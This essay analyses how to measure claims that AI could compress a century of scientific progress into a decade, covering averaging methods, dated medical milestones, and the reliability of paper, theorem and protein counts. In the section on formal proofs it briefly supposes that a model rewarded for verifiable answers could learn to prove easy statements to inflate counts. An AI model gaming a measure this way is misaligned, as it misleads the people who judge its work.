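combined speed = (average of speed^θ)^(1/θ).

The combined speed is the arithmetic mean when θ (theta) is 1, the harmonic mean when θ is −1, and close to the geometric mean when θ is close to 0. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the combined speed approaches that of the slowest field, which is 1 in our example. For the combined speed to reach 10, θ has to be at least 0.4.

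The geometric and harmonic means of speeds both fall to zero if one field, such as biomedicine, stops completely, even if mathematics makes five centuries' worth of progress. We can avoid this by averaging how advanced each field is instead of how fast it moves. Suppose each field's level normally grows 1% a year. After our decade, mathematics has had 500 years' growth, biomedicine 40 and physics 10. The harmonic mean of the three levels has risen 1.9-fold, which is equivalent to about 64 years of normal growth, or a compression factor of 6.4. If biomedicine had made no progress, the factor would have been 4.5.

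Averaging levels also raises the geometric mean from 5.8 to 18. Anyone who reports a combined factor therefore has to say both what they averaged and how.

### Average progress or the weakest link?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that a century of progress could arrive without any progress in medicine requires something close to an arithmetic mean. They concede in a footnote that average rates of progress across fields don't translate directly into TFP growth, because an industry can shrink as it becomes more productive. The results of their TFP model therefore don't automatically apply to the average they defend.

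Economists who study "weak links" think that slow parts limit the whole. Charles Jones, one of these economists, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that we have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people did in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

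Jones and Tonetti work out how much it would help if machines became infinitely good at part of what the economy does. If that part accounts for a share *s* of income, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ (sigma) measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. It equals 1 ÷ (1 − θ), so the harmonic mean corresponds to a σ of ½. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. With a third of the economy infinitely automated, output would rise by only 18%. At a σ of ½ it would rise by 50%, and at ¾ it would more than triple. At 1 or above there would be no limit.

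So the answer depends on how well fast progress in one field can make up for slow progress in another, which nobody has measured. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reports evidence from research itself. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor compared teams working in the same field, across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found that θ was below zero throughout, with a median of about −1. This suggests that a brilliant co-author can't fully make up for a weak one, but it doesn't show whether fast mathematics can make up for slow physics.

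He also thinks bottlenecks apply at two levels. They limit how fast each field moves, because AI speeds up only some of the tasks its research requires. They also limit how much the economy gains from a few fast fields, because it needs progress in the others too.

Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, come closest to a direct test. They compared TFP growth in 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007 with TFP growth among each industry's suppliers. Doubling the variance of suppliers' TFP growth went with about 0.9 percentage points slower growth in the industry they supplied, which would not happen if only the average mattered. Firms also patented less when the areas of technology they drew on were advancing unevenly, so the pattern seems to apply to ideas as well as to parts.

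The evidence is correlational, so something else could have both slowed an industry and made its suppliers' progress less even. Predicting suppliers' progress from technology abroad gave similar results, which makes this less likely. *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, a published reply, objects that the original paper does not address the main changes in productivity growth since the Second World War, including the speed-up in the mid-1990s.

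Some critics accept the weak-links argument but expect AI to remove the weak links quickly. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects earlier automation. If every field sped up tenfold, all the means would give 10, so the choice of mean would no longer matter.

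### When fields depend on one another

Averaging makes the most sense when fields can advance separately. For example, mathematicians can prove a theorem without waiting for physicists to discover a particle, and vice versa. If we want to know how much more people understand about the world, it seems reasonable to add up progress in each field, so that a large gain in one can compensate for a small gain in another.

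The weak-link view fits better when the goal requires progress in several fields. AlphaFold greatly sped up the prediction of protein structures, but Benjamin Jones argues that this alone did little to speed up drug design, which involves many other steps. Longevity has the same problem, because a patient cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of electric cars, where better software and sensors couldn't make up for heavy batteries that stored little energy. Fully electric cars for the mass market had to wait for lithium-ion cells.

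When a slow field catches up, it can also increase the benefit of progress already made in other fields. The three economists in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* predict that productivity will take off if lagging industries catch up, though they call this prediction "perhaps even rash". If they are right, a decade of very uneven progress could look disappointing on a weak-link measure and still make the next decade exceptional.

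Some fields could stop being bottlenecks because researchers find a way around them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that simulations could often replace physical experiments in areas such as materials science and robotics, and that AI could put enormous effort into designing the few experiments still needed. Computer science would then substitute for laboratory work. But simulations usually need experimental data first. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining with X-rays and other tools from physics. Fields may therefore depend on one another over a century even if they look independent over a decade.

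This suggests that an arithmetic mean is defensible for a knowledge figure that covers many separate fields, but that a use figure for something like longer lives needs a mean that gives more weight to slow fields.

### What existing indices do

The UN intellectual property agency's Global Innovation Index ranks countries using about 80 indicators. Half of the score comes from five groups of inputs, such as education and research, and half from two groups of outputs. Each output group therefore counts two and a half times as much as each input group. Someone building an index of scientific progress could easily create unequal weights like these by accident when grouping the fields. The Global Innovation Index also scores countries relative to one another, so it is much better for ranking them in one year than for measuring whether innovation worldwide has sped up.

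The UN's Human Development Index combines health, education and income. In 2010 the UN switched from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. The designers had to decide how far one kind of progress can make up for another, and they stated their decision openly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, doesn't rely on its designers to choose weights. It uses a method from school exams to combine AI systems' scores on dozens of tests. A statistical model uses all the scores to estimate each system's capability and each test's difficulty at the same time. This works because systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others. We can't assume that fast progress in one scientific field goes with fast progress in others. In our example, no single speed would describe both mathematics at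 50 and physics at 1, and a model that estimated one would hide the gap between them, which is the most important fact about the decade.

The index also has no natural zero, so a system with twice the score isn't twice as capable. We could still compare the points gained per year before and after some date, which is all a compression factor requires. But this works only if a point represents the same amount of progress at every level, which would be hard to establish for AI systems and even harder for science.

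### A profile by field

We could instead publish a separate factor for each field and let readers combine them. For our invented decade, with invented use figures, it might look like this:

| Field | What we measure | Factor for knowledge | Factor for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solved problems, weighted by importance | 50 | Not measured |
| Biomedicine | Major discoveries; treatments in wide use | 4 | 1.5 |
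| Experimental physics | Precision of measurements | 1 | 1 |

Testing Amodei's claim requires only the biomedicine row, where the factor of 4 is just below 5, the lowest figure his ranges allow.

A profile also shows where the bottlenecks are, and fields could differ greatly. In Benjamin Jones's model, with θ at −1, infinitely capable AI that takes over 90% of the tasks human researchers now do in a field could speed it up by as much as 225 times per dollar spent. If AI could take over only 25% of the tasks, the limit would be 4 times, so an average of the two figures would describe neither field.

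The main objection to a profile is that AI companies could quote the best row and ignore the others. A profile also can't settle MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim, which is about the total. Both problems are smaller if somebody fixes the list of fields and their weights before the decade starts and publishes all three means next to the profile. We would then report our example as "2.4 to 18, depending on how far fields can replace one another". With three equally weighted fields, the harmonic mean of speeds can reach 10 only if every field moves more than 3.3 times as fast as before.

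## Can the claim be turned into a list of dated milestones?

Testing Amodei's claim requires only the biomedicine row of a field-by-field profile. For that row, *Machines of Loving Grace* lists the advances he expects from a compressed century of biology. If we gave each one a precise definition and a date, we could check which had happened without first agreeing on how to count discoveries.

### What Amodei listed

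He warns that the list has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

| Area | What he expects | Exceptions he allows |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving strains, such as those that breed in hospitals |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers |
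| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases by screening embryos; cures for most people who already have one | Diseases that affect a large fraction of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Damage that patients already have |
| Diabetes, obesity, heart disease, autoimmune disease | Improved treatment | None |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy |
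| "Biological freedom" | Full control over weight, appearance and reproduction | None |
| Lifespan | Double, to 150 years | Nobody may know in time |

Only Amodei's predictions for cancer and lifespan include numbers. His prediction of "improved treatment" for heart disease would come true in almost any decade, since deaths from it have already fallen by more than half. He also writes only that a 95% fall in cancer seems possible, so a 60% fall would not strictly contradict him. To score his forecasts, we would need him to give a probability for each one.

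A 95% cut in cancer death rates is more than a century of progress by Amodei's own baseline. He says that these rates have been falling about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall 87% in a hundred years (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a 95% cut would take 148 years. Making that cut in ten years would require death rates to fall 26% a year, a compression factor of about 15. If the baseline were instead a constant annual fall of 2% of today's level, the same cut would take 48 years and the factor would be just under 5.

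### Three resolvable questions

A resolvable question needs a quantity, a threshold, a data source, a judge, a deadline and a rule for starting the clock. The table gives the first four for three of the advances. Apart from the 95%, the thresholds are one possible reading of Amodei's words.

| | Cancer | Alzheimer's disease | Infectious disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | US cancer deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age | New cases of dementia in a randomised trial of a preventive treatment | Diseases with a vaccine or treatment that prevents at least 90% of deaths, from a list of the 20 deadliest infections |
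| Threshold | 95% below the rate in the year before the clock starts | 80% fewer cases than on placebo, over at least three years | 18 of the 20 |
| Data source | National death records | Published trial results | Published trial results |
| Judge | Anyone who can read the official figures | Three neurologists without ties to AI or drug companies | Five infectious-disease specialists without such ties |

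All three have the same deadline, the end of the tenth year after the clock starts.

"Most cancer" could mean most deaths, most new cases or most types of cancer. Deaths are the easiest to measure, but Amodei's forecast also covers new cases, which depend on how much doctors screen. If AI-designed scans find tiny tumours that nobody notices today, recorded cases will rise even if patients are better off. The adjustment for age matters because people saved from heart disease live long enough to get cancer, which would push up the unadjusted cancer death rate.

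Alzheimer's begins years before symptoms appear, so a treatment that works only in healthy 50-year-olds could not show an effect on dementia within the decade. A question with a ten-year deadline therefore favours treatments that still work in older people at high risk. Amodei avoids this problem by writing that there is a good chance Alzheimer's can "eventually" be prevented, but "eventually" sets no date by which the forecast could be judged wrong.

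For infections, someone has to choose the 20 diseases in advance, so the list would leave out a new pandemic virus. The word "natural" also excludes engineered germs, and people may dispute whether a germ was engineered.

Lifespan is the hardest item to turn into a question, because nobody can show within ten years that people will live to 150. Amodei guesses that the most important thing researchers need is a reliable biological marker of ageing, one that a drug can improve only by slowing ageing. We could therefore ask about an earlier step: whether the US Food and Drug Administration will approve a drug based on such a marker by the deadline. This would test whether researchers are on the way to a longer lifespan, which is a much weaker claim than doubling it.

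### Starting the clock

The rule for when the decade starts is harder to write than any of the thresholds, because it has to define powerful AI, and Anthropic's wording has shifted. Amodei's essay defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the company's prediction precise enough to check. It reports that in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government it expected powerful AI by early 2027, and described it as "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners. A system that only matched the prizewinners would start the decade under the second wording but not the first.

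Even careful readers can get the start date wrong. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection on the forum LessWrong, jessicata originally filed MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim under 2035, ten years after they published it. She replaced the entry after a commenter pointed out that their decade begins only when AI reaches a certain level.

One solution is to ask each question in two versions. The first would have a deadline of October 2036, the end of the 7-12 years that Amodei gave for an aggressive timeline. It needs no definition of powerful AI, but Amodei's claim could fail just because powerful AI arrived late. In the second version, a panel would vote every January on whether a system with all the properties Amodei lists exists, and the ten years would start when two thirds of its members first said yes. If that hasn't happened by a date set in advance, such as 2045, the panel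 should declare the question void, so that defenders of the claim can't wait forever.

The second version could take a very long time to resolve. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that AI experts' median year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The decade would end around 2037 if Anthropic is right and around 2060 if the median expert is right.

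### When would each item have happened anyway?

A list of milestones reached isn't enough to calculate a compression factor. If researchers prevent Alzheimer's in 2038, that could be 60 years of progress or only two years, depending on when they would have managed it without AI. Each milestone therefore needs a baseline forecast, which should be human-only because the claim refers to unaided biologists.

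Amodei implicitly forecasts that human biologists would have completed the whole list within about a century. That seems too optimistic for doubling lifespan. Life expectancy did nearly double in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, which did little to raise the oldest age that people reach. Doubling lifespan would count as a century of progress under his baseline, but as more than three centuries under the long-run trend in record life expectancy.

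For a better baseline, we could ask specialists in each disease, before the decade begins, for the year by which they would give the advance a 50% chance if AI stayed at its present level. Nobody could check these answers later, and experts can be badly off. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests. If medical specialists are equally pessimistic about medicine, their dates will be too late, and each advance that arrives will seem to show more compression than there was. We could partly correct for this by also asking them about advances due in the next three years, before AI has changed much, and seeing how far off they were.

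### Turning hits into years

Suppose the decade starts at the beginning of 2030, and we check the list at the beginning of 2040. The cancer dates below follow from the 2% trend, but the others are invented.

| Milestone | Expected without AI | Reached by 2040? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths down 15% | 2038 | Yes |
| Vaccine or treatment for 12 of the 20 infections | 2045 | Yes |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's | 2055 | No |
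| Cancer deaths down 50% | 2064 | Yes |
| Cures for half of a fixed list of genetic diseases | 2070 | Yes |
| Vaccine or treatment for 18 of the 20 infections | 2090 | No |
| Cancer deaths down 95% | 2178 | No |

Researchers reached four of the seven milestones. Without AI, they would have reached four by 2064, so the decade contained 34 years of progress, a compression factor of 3.4.

A stricter rule would count only up to the last milestone before the first miss, which is 2045, for a factor of 1.5. A more generous rule would use the most advanced milestone reached, which is 2070, for a factor of 4. Matching the number of hits is a reasonable compromise, because an early success in one disease can make up for a late one in another.

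The smaller cancer targets give partial credit. With only the 95% target, a decade in which cancer deaths halved would earn no credit. But three of the seven milestones are now about cancer, so cancer has the largest weight.

This list also could not produce a factor of 10. Reaching six milestones would give a factor of 6 and reaching seven would give nearly 15, because none is due between 2090 and 2178. To test the claim, we would need several milestones due around 2130, such as an 87% fall in cancer deaths. We would also need some due within the decade, so that an ordinary decade scores about 1 instead of zero.

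The milestones are also not independent, because they all depend on how capable AI becomes and how quickly trials can run. If eight independent milestones each had a 50% chance, the chance of missing all eight would be 0.4%, and a complete miss would be strong evidence against the forecaster. Because these milestones will tend to succeed or fail together, a complete miss is more likely than that and is weaker evidence.

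### Existing forecasts

The closest existing project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), one of the panel's first three surveys was about AI in scientific discovery. Its experts were computer scientists, people working in industry, economists and policy think tank researchers, with no separate group for biologists or doctors.

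Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the spread of experts' answers to two questions. One was about the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts said 81%, and the least optimistic quarter said 30%. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, this will have happened more than a decade before 2040. That would be evidence that these experts underestimated AI in mathematics, but the survey had no question about when humans would have solved a problem alone, so we can't convert the result into years of progress.

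The other question asked how much of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI discovered. The top quarter said 50% and the bottom quarter 10%. This measures AI's share of progress, which is a poor guide to how fast progress happens. If companies used AI to find every new drug but found no more of them than before, the share would be 100% and the compression factor would be 1.

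The share is also hard to determine. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a page from a company that sells AI services, points out that the FDA's approval records don't show whether AI was used to discover a drug, so trackers can disagree about which approval was the first. It cites an analysis that found 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials, 60 of which had finished the first phase. As of July 2026, no AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).

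LEAP's best-known figure shows how much the exact question matters. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. But as a critic noted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, the average answer would be 23%, even though no expert would give "rapid" any chance of being the majority view. The institute has since corrected its report, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

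Vague words can make a question useless. The forecasting site Metaculus once asked whether Jeff Bezos would undertake a "seismic" development in longevity before September 2021. Sixty-five people made forecasts, but Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* lists the result as "Ambiguous", so their forecasts couldn't be judged right or wrong.

### Bets and judges

People who bet their own money have replaced vague words with an outside standard of quality and a price limit. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at 3:1 odds that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for $100,000 or less each. The price limit rules out a success that would be too expensive to repeat.

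The other bet, for $1,000, depends on whether AI has produced any "interesting" mathematical research by the end of 2030. "Interesting" is as vague as "seismic", but the two sides agreed to let Litt decide. *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group that would judge questions that data alone couldn't settle. A council would suit Amodei's items on mental illness and genetic disease, where somebody has to decide what counts as a cure.

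But a judge can't settle a forecast that doesn't specify what quantity to measure. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata marked this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines isn't what matters. A commenter replied that Amodei may well have meant the number of lines. The same collection quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that AI might help cure all disease "within the next decade or so", which is bolder than Amodei's list and has no threshold below "all".

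### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that aims to use AI to "double the productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade.

Doubling research productivity is a much smaller goal than the compression claim. If productivity means progress per unit of research effort, and it rises steadily to twice its present level while effort stays the same, the decade will contain about 14 years of progress at today's rate, compared with 100 under the claim. Doubling would still be a sharp change from the recent trend. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity in the US economy has been falling about 5% a year, so after ten more years it would be around 40% lower. Doubling would leave it more than three times as high as that.

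But other measures, such as patents per unit of research, have risen, so doubling them would be less of a break with the past. The target therefore means little without a stated measure and starting value, and the department doesn't seem to have published either. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports a speech in which the programme's director, Darío Gil, applied the target to the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". The article describes the measurable outcomes as "myriad". *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists how to define and track research output among the unresolved questions.

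*Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president by his science adviser, proposes "a simple measure of success" for American research as a whole. In ten years, researchers should be able to say they are free to pursue vital questions they could not pursue before. We could survey researchers about this, but their answers would show how free they are, not how fast science is moving.

The Institute for Progress, another think tank, has called on the department to set "quantifiable outcomes". It notes that the programme has 26 challenges while the Manhattan Project had one goal, and that a recent call for applications listed 21 priority areas that only partly overlap with the 26. It wants the department to choose a few and say, for example, how much it intends to cut electricity costs. One challenge already comes close, as it aims to build nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating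 costs by more than half. The institute advises Congress to provide more money once the goals are clear and then hold the department to them.

Meeting those goals would be valuable, but it would not show that research productivity had doubled. A reactor might be built faster because the government issued permits faster. To connect the goals to research productivity, somebody would have to estimate how long each goal would have taken without the programme, as with Amodei's list.

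### Do lists measure the right things?

People can only list advances they can imagine, and a biologist in 1990 would not have listed CRISPR gene editing. If AI turns out to be best at finding things nobody was looking for, a list will understate its contribution.

Amodei's main list is less exposed to this problem, because it lists goals and leaves the methods open. A doctor in 1925 could have listed a cure for tuberculosis without knowing that it would come from a soil microbe. The list will still miss advances that serve goals nobody has thought of. A panel could add these when the decade ends and estimate when each would have happened without AI. Their estimates would probably be too early, since discoveries look more obvious in hindsight, so the additions would be more likely to understate compression than to exaggerate it.

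Lists may also favour famous problems because, once a milestone is public, companies and governments have a reason to concentrate on it. This matters less for cures than for most targets, since a cure for Alzheimer's is useful whatever the company's motive for developing it. But the work may come at the expense of diseases that are not on the list, and the compression factor would then be too high for medicine as a whole.

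The dates also depend on regulators. Kratsios reports that the FDA no longer requires two clinical trials by default and will accept one well-designed trial with supporting evidence. Some drugs will therefore reach patients sooner, even if scientists discover them no faster. If the experts gave their baseline dates before the change, anyone using the list would wrongly credit AI with those gains. Stricter rules would make AI's contribution look smaller than it was.

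We can reduce this problem by recording the date of the first successful trial as well as the date of approval. Approval rules affect the trial date much less, though regulators still decide which trials can begin. We can also ask the experts to state which rules they are assuming and to revise their dates if the rules change. They should make these revisions without knowing which milestones researchers have already reached.

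## Which measures survive when AI mass-produces the thing counted?

Companies can aim at any measure of progress, including a published list of milestones. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them to steer the economy. People now usually state Goodhart's law more generally, as the claim that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

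A count can also become misleading when nobody is trying to inflate it. Counts of papers, patents and theorems used to track progress, at least roughly, because each item took months of skilled work. Researchers had to choose which ideas were worth that time, so a paper's existence was some evidence that a capable person thought the idea was good. If AI can write the paper in an afternoon, most of that evidence disappears.

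Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers write up every idea worth more than a paper costs them. One in ten of the ideas worth at least a given amount is worth at least ten times that amount, and the best idea is worth 1,000 times the cost of a paper. If AI cuts that cost to a tenth, researchers will write ten times as many papers. But the extra papers were not worth writing before, so the total value of the research rises by only a third (from ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2). Counting papers would give a compression factor of 10 when the value had risen 1.3-fold. This assumes that AI only makes papers cheaper. An AI that also had better ideas than people would add highly valuable papers too.

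### Papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated how much AI has already raised the number of papers. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They built a detector by comparing human-written abstracts with versions a language model had rewritten, and counted each author as an AI adopter from their first flagged abstract. They then compared adopters with similar authors who had not adopted AI.

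After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computing), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences). The gains were largest, up to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because AI saves the most time for people writing in a second language.

To measure quality, researchers checked which preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Polished, complicated prose used to be a weak sign of careful work, and it no longer is. This comparison does not measure how much the average paper has improved or worsened.

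The gains in output may also be partly an artifact of how adoption is dated. Researchers post more abstracts in productive years, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so the apparent date of adoption may fall in years that would have been productive anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation. Their data also end before much more capable models arrived.

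AI may change what scientists study as well as how much they publish. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2024) reports that scientists who use AI publish more and get more attention, but that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics. In the version published in Nature, AI users published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by about 5%. One explanation is that AI works best on questions that already have plenty of data. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI will have to help scientists gather new kinds of data, not only analyse what they have, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cite younger and less famous work, which is compatible with a narrower focus because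 scientists can read more widely while working on fewer topics.

When papers are easy to produce, they can fill the literature with errors. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES, a large American health survey whose data anyone can download, to link a single factor, such as a blood measurement, to a single disease. Researchers published about four of these a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The survey contains so many factors that some will appear to be linked to any disease by chance. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for this to 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the links remained statistically significant. They suspect that AI contributed to the surge, but they could not prove it.

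Peer review is not a reliable filter either. Hindustan Times reports that a paper by an "AI scientist" from the Tokyo company Sakana AI passed the first round of review for a leading AI conference, which almost a third of the human-written papers failed. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), an independent evaluation found that 42% of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors.

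Archives, journals and funders have responded by making it harder to submit work:

- In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. By October 2026 arXiv also had a cap on preprints, as a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) shows.
- The publishers PLOS and Frontiers tightened their checks on papers that rely on open health databases.
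- The US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

These limits protect reviewers, but they also make paper counts a less useful measure. Once an archive caps submissions, the number of papers partly reflects the cap, much as the number of US patents once tracked the number of examiners.

### The 722 manuscripts

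Mathematics has the strictest check of any field, so it is a good place to see how far checking can keep a count of results meaningful. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. Nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had estimated that finding ten other solutions would cost roughly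 $2,000 in all.

Sources give different figures for the share of results that have a formal, machine-checked proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) cites the repository's figure of about 42% of the main results. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, the company had published about 50% of the results without full verification. The figures may differ because OpenAI keeps adding formal proofs and one manuscript can contain several results.

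OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

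Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read were better at citing other people's work. But many of the results matter a great deal to specialists. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medalist, wept after finding that they included 16 problems he had worked on for years.

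We could therefore count the release as 722 manuscripts, as 372 families, or as about 156 formally checked results (42% of 372, if each family has one main result). If Buzzard's ratio of seven in thirty held for the whole release, about 170 manuscripts would be relevant to specialists, though he is one mathematician in one field. The largest of these counts is more than four times the smallest, and none of them accounts for how important each result is.

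The number of solved problems also depends on who chooses the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If so, a company could raise its count by having its model invent more problems.

We could avoid this by using a list that somebody else wrote. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems when he died in 1996, and IO+ reports that Google DeepMind's AI solved nine of them with proofs checked in Lean. But even a fixed list has to be kept up to date. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5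 math breakthrough that never happened*. The site that lists the problems had marked them "open" because Thomas Bloom, who runs it, did not know of a solution.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model could not solve. If, for example, the 372 results came from 4,000 attempts, the success rate was about 9%, and OpenAI could double its count by attempting twice as many similar problems. A success rate on a fixed list is much harder to inflate. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the mathematicians' advisory group OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power and statistics on the number of attempts, but not the prompts.

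AI companies may also be training their models to produce the formal proofs we would count. They reward models for answers that software can verify, and Hindustan Times reports speculation that the manuscripts were a by-product of such training. Formal proofs would then be subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Lean makes it very hard to fake a proof, but a model could learn to prove easy statements instead of ones that mathematicians care about.

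Lean also cannot check that a result is new or that it answers the original question. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints about the ten August results, all of which had formal proofs. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that OpenAI's formally checked proof about Yang–Mills theory proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official Millennium Prize Problem statement excludes.

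### Predictions and researcher-years

AI companies sometimes measure a model's output by how long people would have taken to produce it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has described this as a billion years of PhD time, which is 200 million structures multiplied by the roughly five years a doctoral student might need to determine one.

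MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world has roughly ten million researchers, so a billion researcher-years would be a century of work by all of them, in every field. By this measure, a single database was enough to make the compression claim true in 2022.

The calculation goes wrong because biologists would never have spent a billion years determining protein structures. They choose proteins that seem important, and in the fifty years to 2022 they determined only about 190,000 structures. Many of AlphaFold's predictions also closely resemble one another. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues grouped them by shape in 2023 and found about 2.3 million groups with more than one member.

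Predicted structures are also generally less accurate than measured ones. When DeepMind released its 200 million predictions, about 35% were accurate enough to match experiments, and another 45% were good enough for many purposes. Terwilliger and colleagues later compared some of the highest-confidence predictions with experimental data. The errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and about 10% of these predictions were too inaccurate for uses such as drug design.

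We can learn more from what biologists did with AlphaFold. The Innovation Growth Lab found that scientists who used it submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of this gain may not be due to AlphaFold, because productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner. Still, 40% is a much more believable measure of faster science than the claim that AlphaFold saved a billion years of research time.

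DeepMind made a similar claim about GNoME, a system that predicts which crystals could exist. In November 2023 it announced 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". Computational searches had found 28,000 stable crystals in the previous decade, or 2,800 a year, and DeepMind seems to have divided 2.2 million by that rate, which gives about 790 years. But only about 381,000 of the new crystals were stable once the others were taken into account, meaning they should not break down into other compounds. Counting only these gives about 136 years.

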